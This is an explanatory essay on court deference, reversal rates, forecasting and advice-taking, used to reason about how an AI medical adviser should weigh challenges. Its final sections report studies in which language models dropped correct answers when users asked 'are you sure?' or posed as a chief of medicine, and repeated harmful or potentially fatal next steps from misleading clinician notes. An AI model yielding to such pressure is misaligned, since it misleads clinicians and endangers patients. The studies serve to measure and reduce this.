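Appeals go to different judges, and how much they defer to the trial judge depends on the question. They decide questions of law afresh, or "de novo", because they can read a statute at least as well as the trial judge can. They overturn a finding of fact only for "clear error", when they are firmly convinced it is wrong, because the trial judge watched the witnesses and they usually have only a written record. They review judgement calls, such as whether to give a party more time to find documents, for "abuse of discretion". Under this test they ask whether the decision was within the range of reasonable choices, since the trial judge knows the case better and several answers may be acceptable. The same test applies to a trial judge's decision on whether to grant reconsideration.

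An AI adviser could likewise give a doctor's view different weight on different parts of the same dispute. A doctor who has examined the patient is the better source on whether the leg is swollen, but the AI can look up the recommended dose in a published guideline itself.

Clear-error review makes appeal judges defer more than the trial judge's better view of the witnesses requires. Suppose an appeal judge reads the transcript, makes full allowance for the fact that the trial judge saw the witness, and still thinks it 60% likely that the witness lied. The appeal judge must still uphold the finding that the witness told the truth, so the deference affects the ruling but leaves the judge's 60% estimate unchanged.

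### Deference to government agencies

American courts have applied both kinds of deference to government agencies, which often have to interpret the laws they administer. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if they thought another reading was better. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations reviewed by the federal appeals courts. The courts upheld 71% overall, and agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied Chevron than when it did not. Some of that gap could reflect which cases the judges thought Chevron covered.

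In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, requiring judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. It left in place the older approach from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). Under that approach, the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives the view "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

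Chevron therefore required courts to follow an agency's reasonable reading of a statute even when they disagreed with it, while Skidmore only lets them give that reading weight when deciding what they believe the statute means. Skidmore's factors could help an AI adviser that has no record of past disputes with the person challenging it. Under them, a radiologist who gives reasons gets more weight than one who just says "no clot". Consistency is harder to interpret. If an agency's view changes with every new government, it probably does not come from the agency's expertise, but holding the same view for thirty years does not produce thirty pieces of evidence.

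Courts disagree on how to use Skidmore. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), written for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, covers 91 rulings from the first 14 months after Loper Bright. Some judges treated Skidmore as optional, some seemed to think it compulsory, and others used it only where the agency had special expertise. In 49 of the cases, the court had to find the single best reading of an ambiguous term. Agencies won 8 of the 15 in which judges used some part of Skidmore (53%) and 19 of the other 34 (56%).

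Goodwin and Holm conclude that Skidmore makes little difference to who wins. Fifteen cases are too few to establish that, and judges may turn to Skidmore mainly when a case is close. A few judges also used it against the agency, for example because the agency had departed from its past practice. Because Skidmore can count for either side, it can be useful without raising the agency's success rate. Jacobi and Mickel, in *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law*, argue that Skidmore now has a central role, whereas McGinnis and Pillari (2026), in *Against Deferential Skidmore*, oppose reading it as a rule of deference.

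In practice, courts still defer to an agency where a law gives it the choice, for instance by letting it regulate as it finds "appropriate and necessary". Courts then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases of this kind, compared with 57% of all 91 cases.

### What reversal rates measure

Appeal courts publish far better figures than most hospitals do on how often a second decision-maker overturns the first. In the year to September 2025, the federal appeal courts reversed 7.9% of the decisions they reviewed on the merits, according to the U.S. Courts. The rate was 11.5% in civil cases between private parties and below 5% for prisoners' petitions. These figures understate how often appeal judges disagreed with a trial court, because they count partial reversals as affirmances.

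A single court can make such a rate misleading. The appeal court for Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of 176 criminal cases, or 86.9%. Without that court's cases, the national rate for criminal cases would have been 5.4% instead of 7.5%. The official table does not explain why the court's rate was so high. Many people convicted over the attack on the US Capitol had appeals pending there when President Trump pardoned them in January 2025, and the pardons may account for many of the reversals. If so, most of these reversals are not evidence of whether the trial judges made mistakes.

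The Supreme Court reversed 74.6% of the decisions it ruled on in its 2024–25 term and has averaged 71.4% since 2007, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007-Present)*. The justices choose the few cases they hear and have little reason to take one they think was decided correctly, so these rates are a poor measure of how often lower courts are wrong. Rates for individual appeal courts are even less reliable. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) lists four cases from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, all of them reversed, while Ballotpedia lists five reversals and four affirmances. With so few cases, a difference in counting rules can change the reversal rate from 100% to 56%.

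None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose trial courts get 100 of 1,000 rulings wrong, and the losing side appeals 60 of the wrong rulings and 90 of the right ones. Appeal judges who spotted every error would reverse 60 of 150, or 40%, four times the true error rate of 10%. If they reversed only the 12 plainest errors, because clear-error review told them to leave the rest alone, they would reverse 8%, which is below the true rate. (The figures are invented.)

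Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, worked out how this kind of selection affects which cases go to trial. In their model, the two sides settle unless

*P*ₚ − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) ÷ *J*

where *P*ₚ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *P*d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, *C* and *S* are the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of settling, and *J* is the sum at stake. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more than settling, they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

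A gap that large is likely only in close cases. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, give an example in which each side judges the strength of the case with some error. If the plaintiff thinks the facts lie exactly on the legal borderline, and the defendant thinks they are one typical error weaker, they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points, and they go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case is two typical errors below the borderline, and the defendant again thinks it is one weaker, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. The cases that reach trial therefore cluster near the borderline, and Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of them whatever the legal standard was.

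Klerman and Lee report that nearly all later models and a large body of evidence support Priest and Klein's basic insight that cases reaching trial are not a random sample. The 50% prediction has held up much less well. Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's conclusion that nothing about the law or the quality of the cases can be inferred from win rates.

Appeals involve a second round of case selection, and their reversal rate is far from 50%. This is probably partly because a person facing thirty years in prison has good reason to appeal even with a slim chance of success. Priest and Klein expected results to move away from 50% when one side had more at stake. An AI adviser's users also differ in how much they have at stake. If frightened patients challenge every diagnosis of serious illness, most of their challenges will be mistaken, even if the AI is often wrong about other people.

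The evidence on reconsideration is much thinner. In Delaware Litigation's *Motion for Reargument Granted* (2022), a lawyer who had written about Delaware cases for 17 years could count the successful motions for reargument on his fingers. That is one person's impression, with no count of the motions that failed. Judges can decide such requests quickly. In the case that led to the Supreme Court's ruling on Rule 59(e), a federal trial court refused to overturn the conviction of Gregory Banister, a Texas prisoner. He asked the court to correct what he called manifest errors, and five days later it replied in one paragraph that it stood by its decision.

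Court statistics cannot show whether judges are bad at seeing their own mistakes, even if judges grant few requests to reconsider their decisions. This is because requests to the same judge and appeals to new ones differ in their grounds, their cost and the people who bring them. A fair test would randomly assign requests to the original judge or a new one, and compare both sets of decisions with a reference standard.

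### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions can be partly checked against outcomes, since the authorities can record what defendants do after release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this to study 62 judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges had to release most people awaiting trial and consider only the risk of "misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A simple algorithm added up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

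A strict judge may see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 the algorithm scored as safest. A judge who ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm did, but wanted to detain more of them, would do exactly as well as the algorithm, so any difference comes from ranking the defendants differently.

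Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released. They repeated this for groups with lower risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at other release rates. Without these extrapolations, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

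With it, the estimate was 90%. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% estimate is more robust. It hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges were probably not succeeding in concentrating on the worst crimes.

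The result compares everyone a judge released with everyone the algorithm would have released, so it does not show that 90% of overrides were wrong. A judge could make many good overrides and still do worse than the algorithm because of a smaller number of very bad ones.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their success was not just luck. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance). But the better judges were hard to pick out in advance. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but the researchers tested several characteristics, so this link could be chance.

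Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way, so Angelova and colleagues think the difference came from private information, meaning whatever the judge could see but the algorithm did not use. Judges usually decided before the hearing, so most of this information came from the written report that also contained the risk score. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release people with an aggravating factor in their reports, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

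The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely moved. Across all the judges, detaining more people after such a case did not measurably reduce misconduct among those they released.

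Twenty-eight of the judges also answered a survey about how they decide whether to require cash bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race. In court, they were more likely to order supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Some of their advantage may come from reducing the risk rather than predicting it better. When a judge releases a high-risk defendant into a treatment programme, the algorithm's prediction may have been correct for release without treatment, just as a drug alert may flag a real risk in a patient whom the doctor plans to monitor.

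In this court, an algorithm that lowered its confidence by the same amount after every override would usually be learning from noise. As with clinicians' overrides, much depends on the reason for the override. The reason may be a fact about the defendant that the score omits, such as a place in a treatment programme, or it may be unrelated to the defendant, such as a terrible case the court had the week before.

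Judges' agreement with an algorithm also needs careful interpretation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that the recommendation made leniency less risky for judges, who could point to it if the defendant committed a crime. A later study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal, while misconduct hardly changed. Their increased agreement probably reflected the election more than any new opinion of the algorithm.

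### Finality and fairness

Courts also refuse to reopen decisions for reasons that have little to do with who is right. The Delaware Superior Court objects to parties repeating old arguments because it wastes judges' time, is unfair to the other side and stops disputes from ending. Until a dispute ends, the winner can't safely spend the money or rebuild the house. Shavell (2010) also treats the design of an appeals system as a balance between correcting mistakes and the cost of appeals.

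Some of the resulting rules would be bad rules for deciding what to believe. EDRM's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) describes a dispute in which the company Standard Fire wanted a court to reconsider an order in light of certain documents. The plaintiff replied that the documents were not new evidence, because the company had always had them and its lawyers had failed to review them in time. That objection is reasonable in court because it gives lawyers an incentive to prepare properly. But if a radiologist finds an earlier scan that was in the patient's file all along, an AI should give it the same weight as if it had seen the scan from the start.

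In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court left standing the earlier decisions that had relied on Chevron, even though some of them may be wrong about the law. People had planned around those decisions. Courts resolved 5 of Goodwin and Holm's 91 cases because an earlier decision of this kind still stood. An AI's earlier estimate deserves no such protection, although a doctor may want a strong reason before changing a treatment that has already begun.

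Courts also have to set a high threshold for reopening a case because doing so is expensive and they mostly uphold or overturn a judgment as a whole. An AI can look at a scan again in seconds and move its estimate from 80% to 78%, so it can adjust slightly for evidence that would be far too weak to reopen a case.

If litigants could win by repeating themselves, courts would favour people with the time and money to keep going. An AI that changes its answer at the third "are you sure?" also treats people unequally, since two patients with identical scans can get different answers if one doctor is more persistent.

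## When does revising one's own estimate improve it?

Revising a judgement helps only if it corrects more errors than it creates. Researchers have counted how often doctors, exam candidates and forecasters improve their own judgements by revising them.

In Hamilton, Ontario, 47 residents quickly diagnosed 16 written cases. The researchers then asked them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully. The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%, and the number of fully correct ones rose from 309 to 322.

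They rarely made a right diagnosis wrong, but they also left nearly all of their errors uncorrected. They changed only six of the 309 right diagnoses (about 2%), so at most 19 of the other 436 (about 4%) can have become fully right.

The residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, the diagnoses they later changed first averaged 0.64, while those they kept averaged 1.25. Revision raised the average for the changed diagnoses only to 0.90. The researchers think the residents lacked knowledge rather than care, since a doctor who has never learned to recognise a disease will not find it by thinking longer. The residents may also have rushed, as they spent an average of 97 seconds reading each case the first time and 17 seconds the second. Those who could reread the whole case changed more diagnoses than those who saw only the main complaint and a photograph,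 but they were no more accurate.

Making people consider alternatives doesn't necessarily help. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students had to list other possible diagnoses before choosing a final one. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Switches from a right diagnosis to a wrong one were as common as switches from a wrong one to a right one.

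### Structured reflection

Sílvia Mamede, who studies medical education in Rotterdam, has worked with colleagues on a more demanding procedure called deliberate reflection. The doctor considers one diagnosis at a time and looks for evidence against it, including expected symptoms that are absent. A trainee who thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia would have to ask why there is no fever, and only then consider a clot in the lung. It is easy to get the steps slightly wrong. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, 11 of 17 residents who explained the procedure on video described it perfectly, but four did not make clear that each diagnosis needs its own analysis, and two did not clearly mention the absent symptoms.

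Whether reflection helps depends on who is reflecting. In an experiment by Mamede and colleagues, summarised in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made medical students less accurate. In another of their experiments, reflection counteracted availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, perhaps after a recent similar case. The review notes that the residents in the first experiment may have benefited just from having more time.

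Reflection can also improve people's answers without making them better at judging how likely they are to be right. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who reflected on skin conditions made more correct diagnoses, but their confidence hardly changed and their calibration did not improve. An AI adviser that gives probabilities would need to learn both when to change its answer and how confident to be afterwards.

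### Changed exam answers

People who change their answers on multiple-choice tests usually raise their scores, and most changes are from a wrong answer to a right one. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), Kruger, Wirtz and Miller point out that nearly all the research contradicts the common belief that people should stick with their first instinct. According to a summary of the work by NYU Stern, changes were twice as likely to produce a right answer as a wrong one. None of the 33 studies in one review found that people did worse because they had changed answers.

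Kruger, Wirtz and Miller attribute the belief partly to regret. People regret changing a right answer to a wrong one more than they regret failing to change a wrong one.

But the exam results don't mean that people should change their answers whenever someone asks them to, because the candidates chose to change answers they doubted. Suppose a candidate has 80 of 100 answers right and changes six, correcting four and spoiling two. Her score rises to 82. If a teacher had instead picked six answers at random and made her change them, about five would already have been right, and her score would probably have fallen. A challenge without reasons from someone who questions every answer is more like the teacher's random choice than the candidate's own doubt.

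The candidate may also notice that she misread the question, or a later question may remind her of a fact she had forgotten. Second looks seem to help when people know enough to do better and do something they skipped the first time, such as checking for a missing symptom. An AI asked "are you sure?" could similarly recalculate a drug dose by another method. If it only rereads its answer, it is closer to the residents who spent 17 seconds on each case.

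### Small steps in forecasting

Forecasters usually revise because something has happened since their last estimate. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters revised their estimates in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events, such as a president losing office by a certain date, and could update their estimates until the question closed. The main analysis covers 515 people and 481 questions.

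The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave the right answer 80% scores 0.08, and someone who gave it 50% scores 0.5. The researchers measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so luck on one set of questions could not create a link between habits and accuracy.

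The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each update. Atanasov and colleagues divided people at the median on both habits, and compared their average Brier scores:

| | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | 0.292 | 0.394 |
| Large updates | 0.374 | 0.432 |

Forecasters who revised their estimates often and in small steps did best. The tournament's "superforecasters", who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season and then worked in teams, averaged about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by an average of 11 points each time. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

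### Are small steps a cause of accuracy?

Small updates seem to be mostly a result of skill. Forecasters who made them were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct.

Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates made the scores worse by as much as 4%. Larger updates improved them by about 0.3%, and 65% of forecasters would have gained from them. Telling people to make smaller updates would therefore have made most of them less accurate, even though people who naturally made small updates were better forecasters.

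Frequent updating looks more like a cause of accuracy. Frequent updaters were no better than others on their first forecasts but clearly better on their last. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so they probably had more evidence to work with. But people chose how often to update, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Among the superforecasters, the link between updating often and overall accuracy was weaker and could have been due to chance.

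The tournament did randomly assign some people to about an hour of training in starting from how often similar events had happened, combining several sources and updating on new information. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their updates were 12% smaller. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates account for 29% of the training's benefit. But the size of the updates was not randomly assigned. If learning to use past frequencies improved people's first forecasts, that alone would have made their later updates smaller.

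Geopolitical news also tends to arrive in small pieces. The researchers warn that their results may not apply where evidence comes in a few large pieces, as it does in drug trials and often in diagnosis. If an AI is 80% sure of a clot and a laboratory result favours "no clot" by 20 to 1, its estimate should drop to 17% at once. An AI that imitated a superforecaster's typical step would drop only to 69%.

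### A test for moving too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to detect bad updating without knowing how strong each piece of evidence was. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in *p* and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, meaning one who follows Bayes' rule from a sound starting estimate, the two must match on average:

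expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

This is because a rational forecaster cannot expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. If you knew that your estimate would be 70% tomorrow, it should be 70% today. For a single change from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Since *q* must equal *p* on average, this difference averages zero, and so does its total over any number of changes.

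If the answer eventually becomes known, uncertainty falls to zero, so the expected total movement equals the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both land heads. They start at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, they drop to 0%, for a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, they rise to 50% and then go to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

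Suppose an AI adviser is 80% sure of a clot. A doctor asks "are you sure?" and it drops to 40%. The doctor then says "never mind, I'm sure you're right", and it goes back to 80%. Each change is 0.4, so the movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 both before and after, so the adviser has removed none. A rational adviser at 80% would expect a total movement of only 0.16 by the time the truth came out, half of what this one has already made.

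One such path is little evidence of bad reasoning, because good reasoning can produce it too. The adviser might have dropped to 40% because of a laboratory result and gone back up when the laboratory said that the sample came from another patient. Augenblick and Rabin work out how much movement would be suspicious in a single case. By their formula, a rational adviser that starts at 80% would exceed a movement of about 2.2 at most 5% of the time. Reaching that level would take seven round trips between 80% and 40%. The true threshold is probably lower.

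A pattern across many cases is much stronger evidence, because chance becomes an unlikely explanation if an adviser's movement keeps exceeding the uncertainty it removes. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main statistical test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, and ten of these round trips would total 3.2. The data would have to include every conversation, since selecting only the cases in which the adviser returned to its first answer could make even a rational adviser look erratic.

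The same principle limits how far a bare challenge can reasonably move an adviser. If an adviser is 80% confident in each of its answers, its later confidence must still average 80% across the answers people challenge and those they don't. If people challenged half of its answers and it dropped to 40% each time, it would have to be 120% sure of the rest, which is impossible. A drop to 40% could be right only if people challenged at most a third of its answers, and at exactly a third, every unchallenged answer would have to be right.

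### What the movement test finds and misses

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 people from the same forecasting tournament. Overall, these forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the drop in their uncertainty could justify. Random error in reporting beliefs would also inflate movement, but it would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Excess movement was also fairly stable among people who made many forecasts, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year.

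A forecaster whose estimates move too much may be overreacting to new evidence or giving too little weight to what they already knew, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The excess movement alone isn't enough to tell which. An adviser could swing between 80% and 40% because it treats "are you sure?" as strong evidence or because it gives too little weight to the scan it has already seen.

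A forecaster can fail the movement test and still be calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence but interprets it correctly. This forecaster's estimate keeps jumping as new evidence replaces old, and the forecaster never becomes more certain.

Conversely, an adviser that ignores every challenge can pass the test, because its movement and its uncertainty reduction are both zero. Adding the true answer as a final step catches some of these cases. If an adviser stays at 95% on claims that are true only two-thirds of the time, its final jumps to 0% or 100% will be much larger on average than 95% confidence implies. But an adviser that is calibrated at 80% and ignores a decisive laboratory result will still pass. The test also cannot detect errors in a move that starts from exactly 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero.

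### Weak and strong evidence

The tournament forecasters seem to have moved their estimates too much in total, yet most would have had better final forecasts if each update had been larger. Both can be true if people overreact to some kinds of news and underreact to others.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) found that people revise their estimates too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. In the simplest experiment, the researchers told 500 people that a green deck of cards had more spades than diamonds and a purple deck had more diamonds than spades. They then drew a card from one of the decks, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from the green deck. If 60% of the green deck is spades and 60% of the purple deck is diamonds, a spade should move the estimate from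 50% to 60%.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. But when the decks were almost alike, so that the card said very little, people reacted as if it were twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they moved too little. In a 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues estimate that people switch from overreaction to underreaction when a card should move them from 50% to about 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They fit the responses with a simple curve:

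perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this curve, a card that should move someone from 50% to 51% moves them to about 52%. A colleague's verdict that favours "no clot" by 9 to 1 counts as only about 5 to 1. Someone who was 80% sure of a clot would fall to 45% instead of 31%.

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by saying that people often know which way to revise an estimate but not how far. When they are unsure how strong the evidence is, they treat it as closer to average than it is, so they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. The effect was larger among people who were less certain of their answers.

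Bare challenges fit this explanation well. "Are you sure?" is usually evidence of an error, but the person who hears it seldom knows how much more often people ask it about wrong answers than right ones. Anyone who treated it as ordinary evidence would revise their estimate too much. A doctor can revise too little after a laboratory result if they know that it counts against the diagnosis but not that it almost rules it out.

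The pattern also appeared outside the card experiment. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which matter little, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, which can decide the game. Prices in sports betting and stock-option markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weakly informative, and too little when it was near. The researchers couldn't observe the true strength of the news in those markets, so they used the time remaining as a stand-in and compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty fell.

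There are exceptions. People may ignore very weak evidence or misjudge which way it points. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features, and that people who neglect more than one of them can overreact to both weak and strong evidence. Their experiments support this. An adviser that overreacts to bare challenges may therefore overreact to good evidence too.

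### How much weight people give advice

When the estimate is a quantity, researchers can measure directly how far someone moves towards another person's view:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor judges a tumour to be 30 mm wide, hears a colleague say 40 mm and settles on 33 mm, the doctor has moved 3 mm across a 10 mm gap, so the weight on the colleague's advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means averaging the two estimates, and 1 means adopting the advice.

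The best weight to give a colleague's estimate depends on how accurate the doctor and the colleague are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight is 0.5 when they are equally accurate and 0.8 when the colleague's typical error is half the doctor's. Any weight between zero and twice the best one is better than ignoring the advice.

Experiments have repeatedly found that people give outside advice too little weight. This matters little when the bias is moderate and both people are equally accurate. A doctor who gives an equally accurate colleague's estimate a weight of 0.3 still gets 84% of the reduction in squared error that an equal average would bring. If the colleague's typical error is half as large as the doctor's, the same weight gets only 61% of the possible reduction. Underweighting therefore does the most harm when the adviser is much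 more accurate, as with the radiologists who gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

The formula works badly for probabilities. If an AI is 80% sure of a clot and an independent colleague is 75% sure of one, the AI should raise its estimate to 92%. Its weight on advice would then be 12 ÷ −5, or −2.4, which wrongly suggests that the AI reacted perversely to the colleague's opinion. The formula also cannot measure the response to a bare challenge, because "are you sure?" contains no estimate to move towards.

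### Adjusting a computer's forecast

Companies that forecast demand for their products often have staff adjust a first forecast made by software. The adjustments are supposed to reflect exceptional circumstances that the software doesn't account for, such as a coming sales promotion. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies and concluded that staff made too many adjustments.

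Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales. Staff had to overcome that optimism to lower a forecast, so they may have needed a better reason to do it.

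Atanasov and colleagues report that in this study small adjustments made the software's forecasts worse, while larger ones improved them. Large adjustments made for no good reason would do far more damage than small ones. If the software's typical error is 150 units, for example, random adjustments of 20 units would raise it only to about 151, but random adjustments of 100 would raise it to 180. Since the larger adjustments helped, the people who made them must often have had information that the software lacked.

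This seems to conflict with the success of small steps in the forecasting tournament. Atanasov and colleagues suggest two explanations. The tournament forecasters were revising their own earlier estimates, and may have known better how far to trust them than company staff knew how far to trust a model. The forecasters also competed only on accuracy, whereas employees may make small changes to show that they are paying attention. To tell changes based on weak evidence from those made only to look busy, companies could ask staff to write down any relevant information the software lacks before they change its number.

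## What do AI advisers do now when they are challenged?

In 2023, researchers began asking language models "are you sure?" and found that many dropped correct answers. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) describes several of these early experiments. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues showed that the question alone made models change their answers and become less accurate. In another, ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against an invalid argument. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reversed 46% of their answers after such a challenge.

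A user who disputes an answer may object to it, suggest another, or do both. Tran tested the two separately on short factual questions, using open models that were mostly small. Models often replaced their own answer with the user's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. An objection alone ("I think that's wrong") made models drop right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong twice, asking repeatedly corrected two, starting a new chat corrected none, and telling the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

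When challenged without new evidence, a model that corrects almost none of its errors and sometimes abandons a right answer becomes less accurate, however accurate it was at first. Retrieved text also changed these models' answers. A retrieved sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors, while one that did not contain it corrected at most 12%. In the worst case, sentences without the answer led a model to abandon 70% of its right answers.

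### Pressure from a senior doctor

In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) pressed nine models from 2024 and 2025 to give up correct medical answers. After three rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept 84% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check again. It kept 42% when the user suggested that another answer was safer for the patient, 37% when the user gave a plausible but false physiological argument, and 4% when the user posed as the hospital's chief of medicine.

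A senior doctor's opinion is evidence, but GPT-4o and two other models had all answered these questions correctly beforehand. If a model is right on 95% of such questions and an independent senior doctor is right on 90%, the doctor's disagreement should lower the model's confidence from 95% to 68%, so the model should keep its answer.

Larger models were not consistently better at keeping their right answers when challenged. Qwen3-4B kept far more of them than Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better than DeepSeek-V3.2. But every challenge in this test was mistaken, so the test could not show whether a model would stubbornly reject a correct one.

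### Clinicians' input on 61 hospital cases

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a more complete test in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They took 61 case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published since January 2024 and ran each case 20 times on 21 settings of eight models. A setting is a model with a given amount of reasoning before it answers.

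Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then did so again with a clinician's notes added. In the expert version, the notes listed several possible diagnoses, including the right one, and sensible next steps. In the misleading version, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

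Expert notes raised the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and all 21 settings improved. Misleading notes lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with a clear loss in 14 settings. GPT-4o's share fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

The gain may overstate how much the models learned from the expert, because a model that copied the expert's list would have scored perfectly. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. The two averages are also hard to compare, because the expert notes included the right diagnosis, while the misleading notes left it out without arguing against it. The models that dropped the right diagnosis after reading the misleading notes resemble the mammogram readers who missed more cancers when an AI had failed to mark them.

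The models also repeated bad advice. Doctors rated how much harm each of 246 misleading next steps could do. GPT-4o repeated, at least once in 20 runs, 90% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 78% of those that could kill the patient. Gemini 3 Pro, with high reasoning, repeated 31% and 11% respectively. The models might have suggested some of these steps anyway. But seeing the steps increased GPT-4o's overlap with them by 34 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by about half a point at most.

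Lopez and colleagues made the advice safer by running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping about 73% of the helpful steps.

### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

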